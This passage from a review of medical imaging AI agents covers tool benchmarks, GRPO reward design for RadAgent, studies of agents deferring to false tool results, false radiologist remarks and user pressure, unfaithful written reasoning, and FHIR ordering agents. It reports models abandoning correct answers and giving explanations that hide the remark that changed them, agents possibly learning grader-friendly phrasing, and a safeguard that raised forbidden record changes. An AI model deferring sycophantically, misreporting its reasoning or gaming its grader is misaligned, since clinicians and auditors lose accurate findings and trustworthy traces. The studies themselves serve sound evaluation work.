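| CheXbench, SLAKE questions | 123 | 85.4% | 78.1% | 82.9% |
| CheXbench, fine-grained task | 380 | 51.1% | 59.0% | 52.6% |

CheXagent, a model trained specifically for chest X-rays, is one of MedRAX's tools. On the fine-grained task, MedRAX therefore did worse than a tool it could have called, and hardly better than guessing. CheXagent's developers also created CheXbench, which may have given their model some advantage.

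This weakness is less visible in the overall CheXbench scores, 68.1% for MedRAX and 64.7% for CheXagent, because they give each task equal weight. The fine-grained task accounts for most of the questions, so weighting every question equally gives about 61.7% for MedRAX and 62.5% for CheXagent.

### The same tools with a stronger model

On ChestAgentBench, the specialist tools raised GPT-4o's score by 6.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer underlying models. Their test is close to a fair comparison of a model with and without the tools.

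| Underlying model | Alone | With MedRAX's tools | With tools and EATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

For GPT-5.5, the tools added only 0.7 points, or about 18 questions out of 2,500. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.5 already reads X-rays well enough to gain little from tools from 2024 and earlier. Its training data may also have included some of the Eurorad cases, since they are public, which would make the tools look less useful than they are.

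EATS is a memory of how tools performed on earlier questions. After each case, the underlying model grades every tool call on five criteria, such as whether the output was relevant and whether it helped to distinguish between competing diagnoses. For a new question, the system finds up to three very similar past questions and shows the agent which tools it used for them and how they scored. The grading doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a hospital could in principle build such a memory from ordinary use. But one of the criteria is whether the tool agreed with the agent's final answer, so a correct tool can score lower when the agent is wrong.

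ChestAgentBench has nearly four questions per patient, so some of the remembered questions may concern the same patient as the new one. Li and colleagues also tried a memory built only from other datasets. With Qwen3-VL 32B, it raised the score from 64.0% to 64.7%, compared with 65.2% for the usual memory. At least some of the benefit therefore carries over to new patients.

### A director that checks its tools

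Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAX sometimes has difficulty when its tools contradict each other. *CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check after each tool call. Its orchestrator, called the director, restates the tool's conclusion, lists what in the image supports or contradicts it, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. A low rating prompts the director to try another tool. The director then decides whether to answer directly or set up a team of specialist agents, which may work in sequence, take separate parts of the case or answer targeted questions.

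Lou and colleagues tested these stages on eleven CheXbench tasks. With GPT-4o as the director, average accuracy was 59.9% without tools, 60.5% with tools, 64.3% with tools and the check, and 66.3% with the team as well. MedRAX averaged 57.1% on the same tasks, below GPT-4o alone. The tools therefore added very little until the director checked their outputs. The director does this by re-examining the image itself, without a separate vision model, so it cannot confirm findings it cannot see.

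Tools made some results worse. GPT-4o recognised the view of an X-ray (for example, front or side) 79.0% of the time by itself, 72.7% with tools and 74.0% in the full CXRAgent system. CheXagent, one of CXRAgent's tools, scored 97.5%, so a fixed rule that sent it every question about the view would have scored higher than the full system on these questions.

Five radiologists also compared reports for 100 cases without knowing which system had written them. They judged CXRAgent's report more accurate than MedRAX's in 84.2% of comparisons. Against LLaVA-Rad, a report-writing model that CXRAgent also uses as a tool, they judged CXRAgent's report more accurate in 50.8% of comparisons, with 6.4% tied. They judged LLaVA-Rad's report more complete in 45.8% of comparisons and CXRAgent's in 42.6%. Most of the quality of CXRAgent's reports may therefore come from LLaVA-Rad.

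### A radiologist's workflow

*RadAgents* builds a radiologist's routine into its design. Medical students learn to read a chest X-ray in the order airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm and everything else. The system has an agent for each of these, an orchestrator that activates the relevant ones, and a synthesizer that combines their results. Each agent has instructions for common tasks. To check for a collapsed lung, for example, the agent first runs a classifier to rule out clear negatives, then locates the finding, uses the lung masks to determine which side it is on, and queries a question-answering model about its size.

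When tools disagree, the synthesizer retrieves three similar X-rays from other patients, with their notes, and uses them as references. The developers built the system up in steps, using the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B, and tested it on ChestAgentBench:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with tools | 61.3% |
| One agent with tools and the written workflow | 63.5% |
| Separate agents following the workflow | 66.9% |
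| The same, with similar X-rays | 73.6% |

The written workflow added 2.2 points and the similar X-rays added 6.7. This fits results from other agent systems, where an extra step helps most when it brings in new information. The full system also scored 69.2% on the fine-grained CheXbench task, above CheXagent's 59.0%, though the single agent with tools scored 61.3%.

The synthesizer resolved many more disagreements between tools when it used a larger model. Of 38 cases with a disagreement, a 4-billion-parameter model resolved 10, the 8-billion version 17 and a 30-billion version 23. The developers also note that the tools limit the system, which handles side views less reliably because most of the tools were designed for frontal ones.

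### RadAgent reads chest CT

Much of the evidence on imaging agents concerns chest X-rays, as Fan and colleagues point out. A CT scan is harder to turn into text because it may have hundreds of slices. CT-Chat, which answers questions and writes reports about chest CT, condenses the whole scan into 256 image tokens before its language model receives it (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *NV-Reason-CT*), so it can easily lose a small nodule.

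One remedy is to examine the chest one region at a time. *CT-Agent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a separate tool for each of ten anatomical regions. It sends the scan to all ten tools at once, with a set of prepared questions for each, and combines the answers. The developers therefore have to know in advance which questions are worth asking.

RadAgent, a separate system from RadAgents, learns this by training. Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, used the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B as the orchestrator. It first asks CT-Chat for a draft report and then works through a checklist with nine parts:

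1. Airways
2. Lung tissue
3. The lining around the lungs
4. Heart
5. Large vessels and the centre of the chest
6. Diaphragm and upper abdomen
7. Bones
8. Chest wall
9. Devices such as catheters and pacemakers

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the checklist, and a radiologist corrected it. For each item, the agent chooses a question and a tool. After every step it updates a scratchpad of preliminary findings, and it writes the final report from the last version of the scratchpad. A doctor can see from the scratchpad which tool output led to each finding.

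Four of the ten tools interpret the scan. Two of these use CT-Chat, one to write reports and the other to answer questions. The other two are a classifier for 18 conditions and Gemma 3, a general model that answers questions about single slices. Of the remaining six tools, two outline organs or fluid, three select slices, and one adjusts the contrast, because settings that show lung tissue well hide detail in bone.

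In one case, CT-Chat asked for the scan instead of answering a question about devices. The agent extracted five slices, asked Gemma 3 the question, and reported several central venous catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker lead.

In another trace, the agent asked CT-Chat about the same item and got a positive answer. Its final report then repeated the checklist's wording, stating that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present", so a reader cannot tell whether the patient has a pacemaker.

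### Learning from groups of attempts

Roschewitz and colleagues trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). DeepSeek introduced it for training models in mathematics. The model attempts the same task several times, and a formula gives each attempt a reward *r*. GRPO then computes the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts:

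A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose four attempts at one scan earn rewards of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training adjusts the model so that the choices it made in the last two attempts become more likely and those in the first two less likely.

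The method doesn't require an absolute standard for a good reward, which helps when some scans are much harder than others. One drawback is that every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless tool call in a good attempt is encouraged along with the useful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains another drawback, which is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which the attempts differ little. Rewards of 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 would give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, as if the last attempt had been far better.

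RadAgent made eight attempts at each scan, with six scans per training step and 150 steps, or about 7,200 attempts in all. The reward combined the quality of the report with the way the agent used its tools:

first 90 steps: R = Q + 0.5D + 0.5C + 0.1S

remaining steps: R = Q + 0.2D + 0.2C + 0.1S + 0.2J

*Q* is the sum of two F1 scores, one for the 18 conditions and one for all abnormal findings, which a language model matches against the original report. *D* is the share of the ten tools that the agent used at least once. *C* is the share of calls whose output went into the report or a later call, and *S* is the share of calls that ran without error. *J* is the sum of two marks, each at most 1, that another language model gives for following the checklist and for calling tools in a sensible order.

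Early in training, using five more tools added 0.25 to the reward, as much as raising one of the F1 scores by 25 points out of 100. This pushed the agent to explore. After step 90, the same five tools added only 0.1.

When Roschewitz and colleagues left out the judge's marks (*J*), the agent stopped following the checklist and its tool calls became less coherent, so rewarding accurate reports was evidently not enough to make it work in an orderly way. When they included the marks from the start, the agent kept to the checklist but wrote worse reports, probably because the marks discouraged it from trying unusual sequences. The neat trace a doctor sees is therefore partly a response to the judge's marks, and the presence of a check in the trace does not show that it improved the diagnosis.

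After training, the agent relied mostly on the draft, the classifier and repeated questions to CT-Chat. CT-Chat therefore supplies both the draft and most of the checks on it. If its 256 tokens don't capture a nodule, further questions are unlikely to reveal it.

The training also weakens one of the main arguments for separate tools, that a hospital can replace them one at a time. The agent has learned to use these particular tools, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest retraining it if the set changes substantially.

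### What a score of 22 means

On the test set of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans and reports, RadAgent's macro-F1 was 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's, a relative gain of 35.4%. From these figures, CT-Chat's score works out to about 16.4 out of 100 (5.8 ÷ 0.354) and RadAgent's to about 22.2. By the same calculation, micro-F1, which gives common conditions more weight, was about 27.4 for CT-Chat and about 32.5 for RadAgent.

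A macro-F1 of 22 is low. If one patient in eight had a condition, a program that reported it in every patient would have an F1 of 22, with 100% recall and 12.5% precision. RadAgent's reports are much more useful than that because they do not list every disease for everyone, but a radiologist could not rely on them to include the important findings and would still have to read the whole scan.

Even before training, RadAgent had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat, so the tools and checklist helped by themselves. On scans from another hospital system, its micro-F1 was lower than CT-Chat's before training and higher afterward. The gains came mainly from conditions that CT-Chat often missed. RadAgent was also more robust than CT-Chat when the user suggested a false finding.

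Single models have since done far better on CT-RATE:

| System | Type | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| CT-Chat, as tested with RadAgent | Single model | about 16 |
| RadAgent | Agent | about 22 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained to write reports | Single model | 39.3 |
| NV-Reason-CT | Single model | 59.2 |
| Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no model | Single model | 62.8 |

The last three scores exclude 37 scans that did not show the chest, so the comparison is not exact, but the exclusion could not explain a 40-point gap. Lee and colleagues also list a retrained CT-Chat at 21.7, nearly level with RadAgent. The RadAgent study shows that an agent can improve on a weak model, but not that an agent is the best way to read a CT scan. Replacing CT-Chat with one of the newer models would probably raise RadAgent's score substantially, but the agent's contribution might shrink, as MedRAX's did with GPT-5.5.

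### Grading reports by their labels

All these CT scores depend on a program that labels which of 18 conditions a report mentions. The program labels both the radiologist's report and the generated one, and the F1 score measures how well the two sets of labels agree. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, a model that finds it gets a lower score for reporting it. A report that puts a nodule in the wrong lung can still get full credit for it, and a fractured rib doesn't affect the score if fractures are not on the list.

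A system can score high without generating any text. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, one team scored 61.8 by using an image classifier to pick an existing report about another patient. Such a report may have the right labels but still be wrong about the size and position of everything it mentions.

The labelling program that graded RadAgent's final test also supplied part of the reward during its training, so the agent may have learned to phrase findings in ways the program recognises. CT-Chat had no comparable training, so some of the 5.8 points could come from phrasing rather than from better reading of the scans.

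The alternative measures also have problems. Those that compare wording give higher scores to reports that use the radiologist's usual phrases. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the model that wrote reports directly beat the yes-or-no model on every such measure, although it recovered far fewer findings. GREEN, which was used to evaluate both CXRAgent and RadAgents, has a language model judge the reports and can be just as misleading. In an example from Roschewitz and colleagues, the patient had large pleural effusions on both sides. A long report that listed many normal findings and denied any effusion scored 0.88, while a short one that correctly reported the effusions scored 0.22.

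Studies with radiologists avoid some of these problems, but there are few of them, and Roschewitz and colleagues graded RadAgent's reports only by computer. In a preliminary study of NV-Reason-CT, a single model, radiologists reported that its help halved their reading and reporting time on average. Self-reported times are weak evidence, and the saving would matter little if the radiologists also missed more findings. Fan and colleagues describe an evaluation of another chest X-ray model in which radiologists' preferences between its reports and those of clinicians varied widely with the clinical setting, so a good result in one hospital may not hold in another.

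### Choosing where to look

A strong general model can take in a whole chest X-ray at once, but not a long CT scan or a microscope slide, which may contain billions of pixels. For these, it has to examine selected parts. In 2026, several teams had the agent choose those parts.

*CT-Navigator* (2026) lets a general model call radiology tools as it browses the slices of a scan. The system correctly answered 79.50% of the 7,000 questions in a benchmark, well ahead of the strongest competitor, but the system's developers also created the benchmark.

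The usual shortcut for tissue slides is to shrink them to thumbnails. *JevNavAgent* (2026) reports that this makes fine detail in the cells unreadable, and that models then tend to answer "yes" when asked about small abnormalities they cannot make out. An agent can zoom in instead, which gives it an unfair advantage in some comparisons. *PathNavigate* (2026), for instance, compares its agent with general models such as GPT-5.4 that saw only a thumbnail. Any advantage over them comes mostly from seeing the cells, so the comparison with PathAgent, an earlier agent that can also zoom, is more informative.

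*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) tested an agent's choice of views separately from its diagnoses. The agent, AdaptivePath, selected a series of views from each slide, and pathologists tried to answer the diagnostic question from those views alone, without knowing how they had been chosen. The pathologists were right 82.9% of the time with AdaptivePath's views, 50.9% with PathAgent's and 34.3% with randomly chosen views. Views at any single magnification were less useful than the full series, which suggests that the agent benefited from zooming in and out, much as a pathologist does. A hospital could use such an agent to prepare slides without relying on it for the diagnosis, but the pathologist could miss a tumour if the agent skipped the only region containing it.

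## What agents do when a tool or a person gives a wrong finding

Most medical tools are statistical models, so an agent that relies on them will eventually receive a wrong finding. If one classifier reports fluid around the lungs and another reports none, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which. A tool's general reputation is only a rough guide. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested six chest X-ray tools on images from several sources. CheXagent was the most accurate on MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, with 80.8%, but the least accurate on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese one, with 50.2%. An older type of network reached 91.6% on VinDr-CXR.

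### The best single tool and an ideal choice

Gan and colleagues measure how much an agent could gain by choosing well. Let *x* be the image, *q* the question, *y* the correct answer and p_k the output of tool *k*. A loss ℓ measures how wrong an output is, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and E is the average over cases. The best single tool has the risk

R_single = min_k E[ℓ(p_k, y)].

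Now let π be any rule that combines the image, the question and the outputs of all the tools, written **p**, into one answer. The lowest risk that any such rule could reach is

R_ideal = inf_π E[ℓ(π(x, q, **p**), y)],

and the gap between the two is Δ = R_single − R_ideal. The gap cannot be negative, because "always follow tool *k*" is itself one of the possible rules.

In this invented example, three tools answer whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs:

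| Case | Correct answer | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Majority | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Any tool |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Right | A or B |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Wrong | A |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | C |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | Wrong | None is right |

Tool A is right in three of the five cases and the other two tools in two each, so R_single is 2/5, or 0.4. Someone who always picked a correct tool when there was one would fail only in case 5, a risk of 0.2. The gap is therefore 0.2, or one case in five. A majority vote is right in only two cases, which is worse than using tool A every time.

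Making the ideal choice in the table requires knowing the correct answer. Tool C disagrees with the other two tools in both case 2 and case 4, but it is wrong in case 2 and right in case 4. An agent could tell these cases apart only if the image or the question contained a clue about when to believe tool C, and there may be none. Gan and colleagues' formula is a little fairer, because its rules use only information an agent could have. But when they measure the ideal on real images, they use an evaluator that has access to the correct answers.

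This makes the measured gap look larger than what an agent could recover, especially on yes/no questions, where one of any two tools that disagree must be right. If six tools each guessed at random, at least one would be correct in 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, of cases. A large gap can therefore mean that the tools have different strengths, or only that they make many unrelated mistakes.

Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Right Specialist*, found large differences in performance among 17 programs that detect disease on chest X-rays. Picking a program at random often gave worse results than using the same one throughout. Their method, ToolSelect, keeps a few dozen past examples of each program's answers and favours the programs that did well on similar images. It did better than the individual programs and random choice.

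### Training an agent to overrule its tools

Gan and colleagues trained an orchestrator, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL, to combine the six chest X-ray tools. Their method, CSRL, uses GRPO, the same form of reinforcement learning as RadAgent. The orchestrator calls several tools and gives a probability *p* that the disease is present. If *y* is 1 when the disease is present and 0 when it is absent, the main reward is

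1 − (p − y)².

When a patient has the disease, a reward based on the Brier score gives 0.99 for a predicted probability of 0.9, 0.84 for 0.6 and only 0.19 for 0.1. The reward also discourages exaggerated confidence. If 70% of patients with a certain pattern of tool outputs have the disease, the average reward for answering *p* is 1 − 0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p², which is highest at p = 0.7.

A second reward encourages the agent to depart from the majority of the tools only when the majority is wrong. The agent gains 0.1 if it is right when the majority is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when the majority is right. Training also shows the agent more of the cases on which the tools disagree, because it can learn little about choosing between tools from a case they all get right.

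Gan and colleagues tested the result on six sets of images, four of them from sources outside the training data.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXzero, the best single tool | 74.7% | 0.510 |
| Best tool for each disease | 73.4% | 0.518 |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as "no" | 77.6% | 0.528 |
| CSRL | 82.2% | 0.578 |

CSRL scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the best single tool, but only 4.6 points higher than a majority vote, which needs no training. On MIMIC-CXR it did about as well as CheXagent. Accuracy and F1 don't measure how well calibrated its probabilities became.

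In further tests on three of the image sets, removing the reward for justified departures lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the extra practice on split cases lowered it by 2.2. An agent trained to use at most one tool reached 70.3%, and its scores on two of the sets were almost identical to CheXagent's, probably because it had learned to call CheXagent nearly every time. With up to three tools it reached 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.8% with all six, so a hospital might get most of the benefit from a few tools.

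### Learning which tool to trust for which question

TEA-CXA, the agent in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, starts from the same Qwen model and has two tools, MedGemma and Lingshu, that answer questions about chest X-rays. When the tools disagree during training, the agent follows different tools in different attempts at the same question and earns a reward for each attempt that reaches the correct answer. It therefore learns the tools' strengths by trial, without anyone having to specify them in advance.

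On the 618 CheXbench questions, TEA-CXA scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. Without TEA-CXA's training, the same underlying model scored 69.3% when it combined those two tools, slightly worse than Lingshu alone.

The published percentages fit a total of 174 questions on which the tools disagreed and one was right. TEA-CXA followed the correct tool on 111 of these (63.8%), and the untrained agent did so on 94 (54.0%). Based on the tools' own scores, Lingshu was right on about 98 of the 174, and at least one tool was right on about 510 of all 618 questions (82.5%). An agent that always followed a correct tool when there was one would therefore have scored about 12 points higher than Lingshu. TEA-CXA scored 3.6 points higher, roughly 30% of the possible gain.

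Most of the disagreements were on CheXbench's fine-grained questions, where TEA-CXA picked the correct tool 56.3% of the time, not much better than chance. Knowing which tool is generally better at a type of question doesn't help much if both are unreliable at it.

Both methods also need training questions with known answers, and, like RadAgent, these agents may need retraining when a tool changes.

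### Errors that look normal

A disagreement warns the agent that something is wrong, but an agent with only one tool has to notice the error from the result itself. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which general-purpose agents used faulty tools. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so they probably caught some of the wrong values by chance.

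An agent can also abandon a correct answer because an automated aid or another adviser supplies a wrong one. Psychologists who study automation call this a commission error. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured something close to this outside medicine. They altered the results that 14 models received from their tools, and looked at questions the models could answer correctly without help. The models adopted plausible false search results on 56.4% of these questions and false calculations on 33.5%. For example, all 14 correctly answered without help that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after receiving altered search results. In a smaller test of four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the rate for searches was still between 33% and 40%.

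In a test with six of the models, telling them to verify conflicting results helped a little. The rate at which they adopted false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the rate for false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%.

Ordinary code between the agent and its tools handles some errors better than the agent does. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, simulated faults in a hospital record system, such as an out-of-date result or one belonging to another patient. Agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the tests with faults, on tasks they could do without them. MedGuard, a program that intercepts each call, checks whether the result belongs to the right patient and reads the record again if it doesn't. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 70.0% of faulty cases by itself, 69.4% with written instructions on how to recover, and 92.2% with MedGuard. However,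 in four of nine set-ups MedGuard increased the number of forbidden changes to the record, even though more tasks succeeded overall.

*EchoMERIT* (2026) describes an agent for heart ultrasound that uses similar fixed checks on formulas, citations and guideline rules. Such checks work well when a rule or a second look at the record can show whether a finding is right, but no simple rule can establish whether a shadow on an X-ray is a collapsed lung.

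### False hints to RadAgent

Roschewitz and colleagues tested how RadAgent, their chest CT agent, responds to a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each of 1,000 scans, they chose one condition and ran the agent with a correct hint about it, with a false hint, and with no hint. The hint was a sentence added to the request for a report, such as "Hint: I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification."

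Roschewitz and colleagues measure robustness by taking the cases a system got right without a hint and calculating the share it still got right when given a false one. RadAgent scored 83.7%, and CT-Chat, the single model that RadAgent uses as its main tool, scored 58.9%. They attribute RadAgent's higher score to the tool outputs it collects along the way, which it can compare with the hint. This explanation is plausible, but a system that ignored every hint would score 100%, even if it also ignored hints from a doctor who knew something the scan did not show.

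Roschewitz and colleagues also looked at the cases in which a hint, true or false, had changed the system's finding to match it. RadAgent acknowledged the hint's influence in 37.0% of these cases and CT-Chat in none. The comparison favours RadAgent somewhat, because an acknowledgement anywhere in its working counted, while CT-Chat writes only a report, and radiology reports do not normally discuss the wording of the request. A doctor who read only RadAgent's final report might miss some of the acknowledgements. A language model labelled the cases and agreed with a second model in 91% of the RadAgent cases that both labelled, so the researchers treat 37.0% as an upper limit.

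### The same false claim from a tool and from a radiologist

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026), a small pilot study, compared wrong findings from a tool with wrong findings from a person. It gave four Claude models 20 yes/no questions about medical images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one condition the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call. In another, the same sentence appeared in the conversation as a radiologist's remark. The table counts only the questions that the model first answered correctly, so every changed answer is a commission error.

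| Model | Correct at first | Gave up the answer after the tool's result | Gave up the answer after the radiologist's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5, the strongest model by the vendor's ranking, abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool's result and in 10 of 13 after the radiologist's remark. The difference is statistically significant despite the small numbers, because Opus 5 never abandoned an answer after the tool's result that it kept after the radiologist's remark. Two other wordings of the remark gave somewhat different figures, the lowest being 7 of 13.

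The low figures for the tool are weak evidence that the models can recognise a false finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it may have resisted the false findings mostly by ignoring the tool. If so, it would gain little from an accurate tool either. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, and in three of those it gave up a correct answer. The other seven cases count as resistance even though the model never saw the false finding.

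Roy and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions. They had planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20, all the models came from one vendor, and the "tool" was a program that returned the opposite of the right answer. Most importantly, the model requested the tool's finding and received it as structured data, whereas the radiologist's finding arrived unrequested in ordinary prose. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the radiologist's authority from the effect of how the claim arrived.

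Other research suggests that the route by which a claim reaches a model matters in itself, though not always in the same direction. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted a false calculation 40.2% of the time when it came through a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied it. For search results, the two rates were nearly the same. To separate source from route in medicine, Roy and colleagues propose presenting a machine's claim as ordinary text and having the agent retrieve a radiologist's claim through a tool. Retrieving a person's claim this way is probably common on a ward, where an agent reads a clinician's report by querying the record system.

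It is also not obvious that a model should hold out against a radiologist. Opus 5 answered about 72% of the questions correctly by itself. Suppose that a radiologist is right 95% of the time and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes/no question, the radiologist is right in

(0.28 × 0.95) ÷ (0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.05),

or about 88% of cases. Deferring would usually be the better policy. The audit used only false remarks, so it shows what deference costs when the radiologist is wrong and leaves out what it gains when the radiologist is right. But this defence works only for people who know more than the model, and several models also give way to people who do not.

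In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user dispute correct answers about scans and X-rays for up to ten rounds. Four small open models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, usually at the first objection. One script claimed no medical authority, and another began by citing a neighbour. Adding an image of a fake prescription had opposite effects on two of the models. Under one script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers without the image and 89.6% with it. Under another, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.7% without the image and 50.9% with it, perhaps because the odd document prompted the model to look at the scan again.

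Training on medical data does not seem to protect against this. MedGemma-4B, the only medical model of the four, gave up 99.6% of its correct answers. *EchoBench* (2025) found that medical models did worst as a group and that claims of authority were among the most effective forms of pressure. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found that medical training made the problem worse. All these models are small or old by current standards, so the rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

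An agent can also take in false input from text planted in a patient's record or on a web page it reads. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a large 2026 study found that safety filters could not reliably tell false claims from true ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

### What a trace can prove

A doctor who knew that an agent had changed its answer after a colleague's remark could judge whether the change was sensible. In the pilot audit, the models' short written explanations almost never mentioned such a change. Roy and colleagues sorted the commission errors into eleven groups by model and condition. In ten groups, no explanation mentioned a conflict between the claim and the model's own view, and in the other, two of 13 did. Most of the explanations cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer.

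In one case, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape. After the false remark, it reported that the diaphragm had lost its dome and added that this agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second explanation would think the model and the radiologist had independently seen the same thing. A language model labelled these explanations and no person checked its labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

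A trace is still useful, but some parts are more reliable than others. The harness logs each tool call and its result, so the log is good evidence of what ran and what it returned. The model writes the reasons, which may have little to do with what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out three conditions for treating such reasoning as a faithful explanation: the steps must have influenced the result, the conclusion must depend on them, and the account must include every factor that mattered. An explanation that describes the image but omits the radiologist's remark fails the last condition, even if each sentence is medically plausible.

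In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) compared the value of logs and reasons. She took correct runs by agents that work with health records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a wrong dose or a skipped blood test. Six language models then judged whether each run was safe. Each model's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged, so a model that flagged every run would score zero.

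Judges that saw only the final answer scored about zero and wrongly flagged more than half of the correct runs. They did better when they also saw the agent's tool calls, and adding the record system's replies raised the score by a further 0.39. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't improve the score overall. When the agent had misreported a value from the record, the reasoning lowered the score by 0.18, perhaps because a fluent account made the false value seem right. A hospital that audits its agents should therefore keep the raw tool results as well as the agent's summary.

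Written reasoning can still reveal a problem. Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs, and in most it contained the correct value. Across all the models, though, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. Roy and colleagues asked for only one sentence of explanation, which may partly explain why the results of the pilot audit were different. A conflict in the reasoning is a good reason for a person to review the case, though the absence of one proves very little.

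Models can explicitly reject false evidence and still switch to a wrong answer. In Ahmed and colleagues' main test, models rejected the fake prescription while still holding the correct answer in 915 conversations, and in 40% of these they later switched to the wrong one. In one reply from a related test, Qwen3-VL-8B called the prescription fictional and wrote that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, but changed its answer to "no". *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their step-by-step reasoning usually stayed almost the same and only the last part changed.

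A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested language models for clinical decision support, reports that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones. A hospital therefore cannot treat an agent's accuracy as evidence that its traces faithfully show how it reached its answers.

The more direct way to find out what influenced an answer is to change one input and run the case again. If the agent reports a flattened diaphragm with the radiologist's remark and a normal one without it, the remark changed the answer, whatever explanation the agent gives. The RadAgent experiment and the pilot audit both use this comparison. A hospital could do the same with a sample of its own cases, but it would have to repeat each run several times, because a model's answer may also change by chance.

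## Agents that order tests and treatment in health records

Hospital staff carry out the orders entered in a patient's record. If an agent orders potassium tablets, a pharmacist supplies them and a nurse gives them to the patient. Cancelling the order later cannot undo a dose the patient has already swallowed. Studies of agents that write to the record therefore need to check every detail of an order, including the drug, dose, route and patient.

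### How an order reaches the record

The FHIR standard splits a health record into units called resources. An Observation holds a blood test result or a blood pressure reading, a Condition holds a diagnosis, and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. Programs read resources with GET requests and create new ones with POST requests.

Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, give a typical task. The agent has to check a patient's latest potassium and, if it is below 3.5, order 10 milliequivalents (mEq) by mouth for every 0.1 below that level. For an invented patient, the simplified requests might look like this:

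```
GET    Observation: patient S1234567, test 2823-3, latest
reply  3.2 mmol/L, this morning
POST   MedicationRequest: patient S1234567, drug 40032-917-01,
       30 mEq, by mouth
```

The test number comes from LOINC, a coding system for laboratory tests and other measurements, and the drug number from NDC, an American system for drug products. Other systems include ICD for diagnoses and procedures, RxNorm for drugs, and SNOMED CT for clinical terms. A record system will usually accept any valid code, even one for the wrong drug. The agent also has to check the date of a test result, because a potassium of 3.2 from last month does not justify treating the patient today.

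MedAgentBench's harness gives the agent nine functions. Six search the record and three create entries for vital signs, prescriptions or procedure orders, so the agent can add to the record but not delete anything. A hospital could restrict the agent further by letting it write only proposals, which FHIR can distinguish from orders, and having a doctor approve each one. This keeps a person responsible for every order, although a doctor who approves dozens a day may stop reading them closely.

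### MedAgentBench

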